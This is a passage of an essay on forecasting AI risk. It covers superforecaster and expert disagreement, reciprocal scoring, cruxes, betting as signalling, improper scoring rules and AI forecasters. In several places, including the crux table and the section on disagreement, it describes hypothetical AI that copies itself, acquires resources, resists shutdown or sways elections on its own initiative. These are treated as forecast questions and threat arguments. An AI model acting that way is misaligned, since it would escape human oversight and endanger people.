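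Their forecasts were too aggressive, but they missed by less than many superforecasters, whose forecasts were too cautious. Even they underestimated revenue. They expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Forecasters who predict AI's abilities well may still predict its effects on society poorly. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, but most of his predictions about politics and culture were wrong. Even forecasters who were right about benchmarks therefore have no comparable record on how governments and companies will respond to AI.

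The superforecasters have also changed their minds. In the XPT, they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In the 2026 panel survey, their median date for general AI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2047, while the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts did. The comparison is rough because the definitions and participants differ from those of 2022. But anyone who trusts experts over superforecasters because of the XPT's AI results is relying on a difference that may have disappeared.

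### Questions for 2030

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute lists these among them:

- whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, says that general AI exists
- when the first publicly known advanced AI system appears
- US spending on computer research, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services
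- the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work
- global temperature, the share of electricity from sun and wind, and progress in hydrogen and carbon capture
- the number of international health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people
- whether nuclear weapons cause significant casualties

The answers will test forecasts made about eight years ahead and show whether people who are good at such forecasts hold different views about extinction. The question of whether Bostrom will say by 2030 that general AI exists could separate the groups most sharply, because the AI experts gave it a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one. Even a nine-to-one result would need careful interpretation, because only five AI experts answered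 the question and the outcome depends on what one philosopher says.

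## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Ordinary scoring compares a forecast with what happened. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts or collect a payment, and if it doesn't, survival will be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave extinction by AI a 0.38% chance by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%. Survival to 2100 therefore has a probability of 99.62% on the superforecasters' estimate and 97% on the experts', so it would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03. For the ratio to reach ten to one, about 86 separate civilisations would have to survive the same danger.

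Brier scores also barely distinguish a forecast of 0.38% from one of 3%. If the true probability were 3%, reporting 0.38% would worsen the expected score by (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, which is 7 cents at $100 a point. Organisers could switch to the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which penalises forecasters much more heavily for giving a low probability to something that then happens. But that penalty would apply only after extinction. If humanity survives, the forecaster who said 0.38% gets the better score under both rules, even if 3% was right.

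Researchers have therefore looked for things they can score sooner. They have paid forecasters for predicting each other's answers, and they have asked people on both sides of the AI risk debate to name nearer-term events that would change their minds.

### Predicting the other panel

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out a method for questions that nobody can settle in time:

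1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two panels that don't communicate.
2. Each person answers the question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and tries to match the median answer of the other panel.
3. The organisers pay each person more the closer he or she came to that median.

Forecasters can have their scores within days, but they can also match each other without thinking about pandemics. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all write zero, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own answer.

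Honest effort becomes the only equilibrium when all the forecasters know that at least one of them always does the work and expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

The second condition is much harder to meet. In the formal model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π. Her best report is

(α × her own estimate + π × the answer she expects from the others)/(α + π).

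If she expects the others to arrive at her own estimate on average, the two terms agree and her best report is her honest estimate. Suppose instead that she thinks the risk is 10%, expects the other panel to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best report is then (10% + 3 × 1%)/4, or 3.25%. The method therefore rewards honesty from people who expect careful colleagues to agree with them, but careful people disagree about AI. The XPT avoided this distortion by asking people to predict others' forecasts separately, which meant it didn't pay them for their own forecasts for 2100.

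Someone with private information has a similar reason to hide it, because the other panel won't have used it. The proposed remedy is large panels whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance they all miss it is 0.5%. This helps with facts, but not with an argument that most of the panel has read and rejected. Friends on different panels could also agree on their answers beforehand, so the organisers need to keep membership anonymous.

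In practice, most forecasters seem to have been honest. After a tournament that used the method, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered an anonymous survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the difference at about 15% on average.

### A comparison with Brier scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with answers. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the last day of the month, including the price of oil, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. They assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

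- The Brier group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy.
- The reciprocal group competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of 17 superforecasters.
- The control group knew that the organisers would draw the prizewinners by lot.

The median score on the main measure of accuracy, where lower is better, was −0.53 in the Brier group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the control group. The difference between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.40), but both clearly beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). The Brier and reciprocal groups spent about the same time on the questions.

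This is good evidence that people will work to match a skilled panel, but these questions were easy for the method. The superforecasters were more accurate than the other participants, so there was hardly a better way to guess their forecast of the price of oil than to forecast the price itself. On extinction, forecasters who want to match a new panel of superforecasters can skip that work, because the XPT's medians are public. They can look up 0.38% and write down something close to it.

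### When both panels make the same mistake

The weakness is clearest in the COVID-19 tournament that preceded the survey about honesty. In August 2020, two panels of about a dozen forecasters each predicted American deaths from the disease and the effect of 13 possible policies, such as a national mask mandate. The panels ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues took this as a sign that the method gives stable answers.

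The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. If each panel's median for 2020 was close to 280,000, a forecaster who correctly said 379,000 would have earned less than one who said 250,000. The 2020 figure was within the range the forecasters thought plausible, so it doesn't prove they were biased. But reciprocal scores could not have exposed a bias that both panels shared.

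Two panels that both put the risk of extinction at 0.4% will give each other excellent scores whether the true risk is 0.4% or 10%. Two panels drawn from people who fear AI would score just as well if both said 20%. Agreement between panels shows that their answers aren't random, but the answer they agree on depends largely on who is chosen for them.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues call such scores a silver standard, the gold standard being comparison with events, and advise treating them warily. They suggest pairing every long-run question with a prediction of the other panel's answer, so that participants get some feedback now and organisers can later check how well the two kinds of score agree. This is sensible for questions that resolve in ten years, but for extinction the later check would have the same problems as any other score.

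Predictions of opinion are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, about its expert panel, at first presented one such prediction as a plain probability. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, in which a blogger called titotal seems to have played an important part. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance. If the experts were all certain that exactly 23% of their colleagues would choose "rapid", they would also be certain that most would not.

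### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a question that resolves soon and whose answer would change someone's view on a larger, later question. Unlike reciprocal scoring, cruxes tie a forecast for 2100 to events that people can observe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough search for cruxes, an eight-week adversarial collaboration in spring 2023 in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute released the results in March 2024.

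The researchers recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and many had been recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

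The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They read background material and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each side could state the other's main arguments roughly as the other side did. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the new attention AI was getting from governments and the public after GPT-4 came out, not to anything a sceptic had told them.

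Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the risk of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the risk of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

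They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Suppose Alice sees a 20% risk of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Writing C for the crux and U for the catastrophe, the value of the answer is

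P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)),

where D measures how far a new estimate q is from an old estimate p:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With base-10 logarithms, learning the answer to the crux is worth 0.0045 to Alice. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the crux gives her about 2% of that value. An event that would transform her view still scores low if she thinks it will almost certainly never happen.

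### The strongest cruxes on each side

The table shows some of the highest-ranked cruxes that resolve by 2030, with each group's median answers. Before considering any of the cruxes, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
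| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
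| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| AI decides or heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |

The best crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning alignment researchers for the concerned and superforecasters for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign that convincing new evidence had turned up. If so, the answer is reasonable but not very helpful, because it doesn't identify that evidence.

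The sceptics would not change their estimates at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. One said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he saw no reason to follow them. Learning whether the researchers halve their estimates would therefore probably widen the gap between the sceptics and the concerned. If the researchers don't, the concerned will become more worried and the sceptics' estimates will stay the same.

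Besides each other's opinions, the concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, and the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would do something dangerous. Several popular topics made no difference to the median person on either side. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems, and whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles.

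### How far the gap could close by 2030

The researchers also compared all 121 possible pairs of one concerned participant and one sceptic to find questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find the three abilities in the third row of the table.

Rosenberg and colleagues use Yael and Blake (both aliases) as a typical pair. Yael put the risk at 22.9% and Blake at 0.2%. Yael would go up to 30.5% if evaluators found these abilities and down to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake would barely move. A positive finding would widen the gap between them, but both thought a negative one more likely, so the researchers expected the gap to narrow by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of 23. Most of that would come from concerned people becoming slightly less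 worried.

The figure is so small for a mathematical reason. Each person's current estimate is already the average of the two estimates they might hold later, weighted by the probability they give each answer. If Yael and Blake gave a positive finding the same probability, and Yael would remain more worried either way, the expected gap between them in percentage points would not shrink. When one person would remain more worried either way, the answer can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two disagree about how likely each answer is.

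The XPT's short-run questions often could not show whether its experts or its superforecasters were the better forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues, several of whom had organised the XPT, acknowledge that the two groups often agreed about near-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. If both groups give an event a 40% chance, the outcome cannot favour either. The XPT's organisers had chosen those questions themselves, and the new project was set up partly to let people who disagreed look for better ones.

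They only partly succeeded. The concerned and the sceptics both gave a 5% chance to a widely accepted theoretical solution to the alignment problem, and they gave similar chances, 65% and 70%, to AI writing long programs without bugs. The METR question separates the two groups much better. The concerned gave a positive finding a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%, so a positive finding would favour the concerned by 25 to one. A negative finding would favour the sceptics by about 1.3 to one.

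The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to raise their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance they will ever raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1%.

### What has happened since 2023

At least one of the questions looks likely to be answered yes. It asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, a problem still open on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reported that AI solved the Millennium problem on fluid flow in September 2026. Aaronson reported that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was on both lists. Under the rules, a panel decides whether AI supplied the key pieces of a solution.

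The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned only 10%, so a positive ruling would favour the sceptics by two to one. The median sceptic expected such a ruling to raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant expected it to lower theirs slightly, to 20%. Both groups had thought hard about what would settle their argument about danger, and by their estimates even the solution of such a famous problem would do almost nothing to settle it.

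The question about long programs may be close to resolving yes. Like one of the tasks in Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, it sets a threshold of 10,000 lines and leaves unclear what counts as bug-free. Other events look unlikely. One question requires 15% of Americans to name AI as the country's most important problem, but at the end of 2025 only about 0.6% named technology of any kind. Another requires investment in AI to fall to a quarter of its 2021 level, but AI companies have been borrowing heavily to build data centres.

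The strongest cruxes will mostly take longer to resolve. The sceptics' top two depend on what superforecasters say in 2030. Superforecasters now expect general AI sooner than they did in the XPT, but that change concerns timing rather than danger. The METR question stays open until the end of 2030, and it resolves positively only if AI shows all three abilities together, in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it.

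### The disagreement underneath

The two sides largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned participants said 2045, and the sceptics said 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and governments or costs that keep powerful systems from spreading.

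The groups also disagreed less when the researchers asked about a wider range of disasters over a longer period. The disasters included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in average well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

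(The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, which makes survival to 2100 somewhat more informative here than for the XPT. Survival would favour the sceptics' 0.12% over the concerned group's 20% by 1.25 to one. The definition of catastrophe matters too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, and found the focus on extinction misleading. But the two groups still disagree about this century under a looser definition. The concerned group gave AI a 32% chance of killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, and the sceptics gave it 1%.

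They also disagreed about what goals an AI would pursue. The concerned argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, and that humans would be an obstacle. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no evidence that it was likely. They thought only a few of the many goals an AI might have would lead it to kill everyone, and that killing everyone would be very hard.

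One concerned participant said that sceptics and concerned people reason in opposite ways. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, so five steps with a 50% chance each give a risk of about 3%. Concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, so three safeguards with a 70% chance each of working give a 34% chance of survival and a 66% risk. Both calculations are correct if the steps are independent and the list is right. The two groups disagree about which list describes the world, and no event before 2030 is likely to settle that.

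Different views about evidence lay behind this. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes and how often elaborate theories about the future fail. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust an argument with several steps. Both groups knew that their own method sometimes fails.

These differences explain why even an obviously important event can be useless as a crux. The concerned participants saw a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by 15% in a single year by 2070, while the sceptics saw a 2% chance. Yet ten participants would become more worried after such a year, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their minds. Some thought the growth would show that AI had become dangerously capable, while others thought it would show that people had learned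 to control it.

These figures come from only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so they don't show how common either view is. But they make it hard to believe that the two sides disagree only because they haven't listened to each other.

### Can people fake a crux?

Saying in advance what event would change one's mind looks like a costly signal, but making the promise is free, and any cost comes only if the event happens. A person who follows the evidence can then keep the promise easily, whereas a dogmatist must break it in public or give up the belief. This is the difference in cost that Spence's condition requires.

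Forecasters can also promise to change their minds while risking little, by choosing an event that will probably never happen or a friendly judge. The median sceptic would multiply their estimate of the risk by ten if evaluators found the three dangerous abilities, but gave that a 1% chance. Experts picked by the concerned side would decide the question about a theoretical solution to alignment. The participants also appear in the results under aliases, so breaking a promise wouldn't embarrass them publicly. None of this suggests that they were insincere, but an insincere person could have given the same answers without risking anything.

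Observers can check whether a forecaster who says good news would lower her risk estimate also says how much its absence would raise it. Suppose she puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of good news that would lower it to 6%. To be consistent, she must raise her estimate to almost 30% if the good news doesn't come. Someone who only wants to look open-minded will announce the first change and not mention the second. The collaboration was weak on this point because the researchers calculated the second figure themselves and never required participants to commit to it.

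Someone who fails to update as promised may be honest but bad at predicting their own reactions. The concerned participants mostly didn't expect new AI policies to affect their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments had started to take notice. On another question, about two AI disasters of increasing size, the median concerned participant would become more worried after ten minutes' thought but less worried after an hour's.

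Keeping a promise to update a forecast also proves little by itself, since anyone can publish a new number without believing it. Matthew Barnett's early concession of his bet on AI milestones is better evidence of an open mind, because he paid before he had to and then changed his own forecasts. A crux comes closest to this kind of evidence when a named person states it publicly, says how much each answer would change their forecast, and lets someone neutral decide the answer. It then shows that the person's belief responds to evidence, which is part of what critics mean by sincerity. It is weak evidence that the person forecasts well or is right about AI.

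Paul Christiano met part of this standard before the Olympiad result, when he wrote under his own name how much a gold medal might change his estimates. The word "might" did not fully commit him to that change, but anyone can now ask him for his new estimates.

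## How betting and forecasting records can mislead

A promise to update has no consequences unless the event happens, and someone who offers a bet risks no money until another person accepts. In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that artificial general intelligence would most likely arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet that it wouldn't, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake, and other experts brought the total to $500,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) listed five tasks, and AI would have to do at least three of them for Musk to win. One was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus used similar versions of the other four, on films, novels, bug-free code and mathematical proofs, in a later bet with Miles Brundage.

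Musk didn't reply to Marcus's challenge, but it still drew attention. Marcus's newsletter had close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours. The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on his website, an AI conference offered to host a debate, and *Fortune* published the challenge.

Suppose someone in Marcus's position had privately given himself only a 20% chance of winning. A $100,000 bet at even odds would have cost him $60,000 on average. If he saw a 1% chance that Musk would accept, making the offer would have cost him $600 on average, which is cheap for that much publicity. Nothing suggests that Marcus was bluffing, but a bluffer could have made the same offer. Making the offer to everyone, as Barnett and Besiroglu did with their seven milestones, would have been riskier.

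In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. An investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stakes against him to $10 million, and Marcus asked Musk whether he would accept in an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. One reader said he would bet $50 million if the money came from venture capitalists. When Marcus found an opponent, Brundage, that December, he risked $2,000.

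Someone who offers a bet that nobody accepts loses no money if they turn out to be wrong. Marcus can fairly say that he would have won the 2024 bet. The 2022 bet looks less safe, since AI has made great progress on long programs and computer-checked proofs. If AI manages three of the five tasks by 2029, Marcus and Wadhwa will owe nothing, and few people will remember the offer.

Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his predictions were hunches. But his silence is very weak evidence that he was bluffing. He was worth about $200 billion, so $500,000 was the same share of his wealth as 25 cents is of $100,000. He could also have expected general AI by 2029 but doubted that sceptics would ever agree that a program was free of bugs. If he would ignore 99% of such offers when sincere and 99.9% when bluffing, his silence raises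 the odds that he was bluffing by only about 1%. A refusal is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who often bets, and the odds offered are good according to a probability they have published.

### A million dollars for attention

Even an accepted bet with a large stake can be an advertisement. In March 2023, after several American banks failed, the investor Balaji Srinivasan bet that hyperinflation would push the price of bitcoin from about $26,000 to $1 million within 90 days. He put up $1 million against one bitcoin from James Medlock, a pseudonymous Twitter user. He conceded in early May, when bitcoin was still below $30,000, and paid out $1.5 million, a third of it to Medlock and the rest to a charity and bitcoin developers.

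Srinivasan could have bought about 38 bitcoin with his $1 million instead of betting it. If his prediction had come true, those coins would have been worth $38 million, whereas winning the bet would have brought him one bitcoin. If the prediction had failed, he would still have owned the coins. Buying was better in both cases, so no belief about hyperinflation can explain why he chose to bet. When he conceded, he said he had spent the money to send a costly signal that something was wrong with the economy. Greg Colbourn likewise said signalling was his major motivation for betting on extinction.

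The payment is decent evidence that Srinivasan was worried about the dollar, but very weak evidence that he expected bitcoin to reach $1 million in 90 days. Even his worry is a little less certain because publicity for bitcoin benefits anyone who owns a lot of it. Someone with 1,000 coins would recover $1.5 million if the attention raised the price by $1,500, or about 6%. A rich person worried about AI could make a similar bet that a catastrophe will happen next year, and observers should treat it as an expensive warning rather than a forecast.

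### The winners people hear about

Suppose 32 members of a movement each make five even bets and choose their sides by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five, so on average one member will have a perfect record and six will have won at least four bets. The chance that at least one member will have a perfect record is 64%, and the movement can then send that member to every debate. An audience that hears only about those five wins will think the chance of so good a record by luck was 3%, even though the 32 members together should have won only about 80 of their 160 bets.

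One person can get a similar effect by stopping at the right time. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes a hypothetical brilliant forecaster, Bob, who stays on a platform just long enough to have a record to boast about. This can also work without skill, since someone who bets on coin tosses and quits as soon as he is ahead has a 69% chance of getting ahead within five bets.

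Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should answer only questions where the probability is below 10% or above 90% if she wants to protect her average. If she knows that an event has a 30% chance, her expected score on it is 0.21, so giving the correct probability worsens her average in expectation. Someone who spends a year predicting that unlikely disasters won't happen this month will get very good scores but learn very little about disasters.

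Where a platform instead rewards the number of forecasts, a forecaster can rank highly by copying the crowd. One of the two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the crowd's median on every question. They also found that at least one of the top ten had been less accurate per question than the crowd.

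A betting record can seem too good for luck to explain and still be unverified. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports meeting the founder of an AI forecasting company who said at a conference that their AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. At fair prices, no betting strategy has more than about one chance in 57,000 of doing that, so luck would be a likely explanation only if tens of thousands of people had tried. But the article includes no account records to confirm the founder's claim.

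Profits can also come from fooling other bettors. In July 2017 an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a poll, apparently fake, that showed the musician Kid Rock leading a sitting US senator by 30% to 26%. Sempere and Lawsen quote a report that shares in the senator's re-election then fell on the market PredictIt from 78 cents to as low as 63, before closing at 70. An elections expert thought the main aim was to make mischief. But anyone who knew the poll was fake could have bought at 63 cents and sold at 70, and this would look like skill in a record of profits.

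### A rule that rewarded false alarms

A forecasting record can also mislead if the scoring rule is flawed. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the scoring rule on several platforms was not proper, meaning that forecasters could improve their expected scores by misreporting their beliefs. One of these platforms was Good Judgment Open, a public site where the company Good Judgment recruits new superforecasters.

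The rule averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed, and the average covered only the days up to then. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that an event will happen in two weeks, and knows that otherwise the question will stay open for a year and resolve as "no". She reports p for the first two weeks and zero afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are her whole score. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. Her expected score is therefore

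0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

Her expected score is lowest, and so best, when p is about 74%. If she honestly reports 10%, her expected score is 0.081, about three times as bad as the 0.026 she gets by reporting 74%. Giving each day the same weight whether or not the question closes early fixes this. Both terms then include the factor 2/52, and the best report is 10%.

Questions about disasters usually have this form, because a disaster can happen on any day, but no one can be sure it didn't happen until the deadline. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a two-year question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. Under this scoring rule, a forecaster could have expected a higher score by exaggerating the danger. They found a similar pattern in a real question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The crowd's early estimates were too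 high, though they doubted that anyone had exaggerated deliberately.

Good Judgment replied that it had pointed out the flaw during the government tournament that made superforecasters famous, but that the other participants had voted to keep the rule. It also said that its superforecasters' private platform uses a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen estimated that exploiting the flaw might have been worth 10% to 20% of the score, while Good Judgment's team was 35% to 72% more accurate than its rivals, so it would have won anyway. The flaw is a reason to distrust some individual rankings, but not to dismiss superforecasters.

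Metaculus avoids the problem. According to its *Scores FAQ*, when a question resolves early, each remaining day scores zero and still counts in the average. It is less clear whether Good Judgment Open has changed its public rule.

Specialists still make mistakes about which scoring rules are proper. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Brier Index and said it was proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Days later, it withdrew the claim in an addendum to *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index uses the square root of the Brier score, which on a single question is the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Scoring by that gap rewards people for claiming more certainty than they have.

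### Contests with a few prizes

Even with a proper scoring rule, a contest can reward dishonest forecasts. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that most real contests give prizes only to the top-ranked forecasters, so forecasters care more about beating others than about their expected score.

Suppose ten people enter a contest with one question and a single $1,000 prize, and all think the event is 70% likely. If everyone reports 70%, they tie, and each can expect $100. Someone who reports 71% instead will win outright if the event happens, so she can expect $700. In longer contests, a forecaster has to exaggerate more to stand out. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% when distorting two of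 the forecasts. A randomly chosen entrant would finish there about 10% of the time, so a prize in such a short contest is very weak evidence of skill.

If a contest's questions are independent, the temptation to exaggerate forecasts fades as questions are added, and is already much smaller at about ten. In the XPT, however, one surprise about the speed of AI progress decided several questions together, so a contest with fifty questions about AI may behave like one with five. An entrant who exaggerates in the same direction on all fifty will probably finish near the top or near the bottom.

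Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, if that score is positive. A forecaster with twice another's score gets four times the money. This still encourages a little gambling, and Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" only when a tournament has enough independent questions.

Witkowski et al. proposed a stricter solution: each question awards a point by lottery, and better forecasts have better chances of winning it. Forecasters then do best by reporting honestly, but the lotteries add luck, so the contest needs many more questions to find the best forecaster. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no significant competition that has used this method.

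Srinivasan and colleagues' own method, WOMAC, does not use a lottery. A single outcome is a poor guide to the right probability. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 60% scores better than one who said 6%, even though 6% was much closer to the true chance. WOMAC therefore compares each forecast with a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, giving more weight to people who did well on the other questions. On real forecasting data, its scores predicted who would do well on new questions better than the usual method's did. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that a contest can make honesty the best strategy if it scores people against the true probabilities, but WOMAC only estimates these, and they have not proved the same result for it. WOMAC also has some of the weakness of reciprocal scoring, because it rewards an entrant for sharing a mistake that the best forecasters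 all make.

### Skill for eight dollars

All these methods assume that the entrant made the forecast. Alexander paid an AI forecasting service $8 to estimate the chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It gave an estimate of 7% in five minutes and cited 212 sources. A rival service's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. At $8 per question, an entrant could buy forecasts for a fifty-question tournament for $400.

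The accuracy of such forecasts is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

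Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast*. It sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections deserve attention:

- The human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered once and largely alone. They normally work in teams and update their forecasts.
- Many of the questions suit machines because databases can settle them. Clients ask about new situations with little data.
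- The AI systems see market prices and may be copying them. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

The institute had itself warned that the 2024 comparison was getting less reliable, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that an entrant who submitted the market price as their forecast would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index. In August the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The institute's own basic AI models scored about 51.5 without the price, hardly better than forecasting 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which was still lower than if they had copied it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better, including the superforecasters,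 who had also seen the prices.

Metaculus runs a more current comparison, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on December 1 that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the lead was 20 points. Good Judgment cited these contests in July as evidence that people were still well ahead, but the latest result no longer supports that claim. Four professionals still beat every individual AI system.

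Under Spence's condition, a good score shows skill only if it is harder for unskilled forecasters to get. A person with no talent for forecasting can now use AI to get nearly the same score as an expert for a few hundred dollars, and organisers may not be able to tell. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Forecasts made with AI are no less useful, but a good score from 2026 is weaker evidence of the entrant's own judgement than one from 2015.

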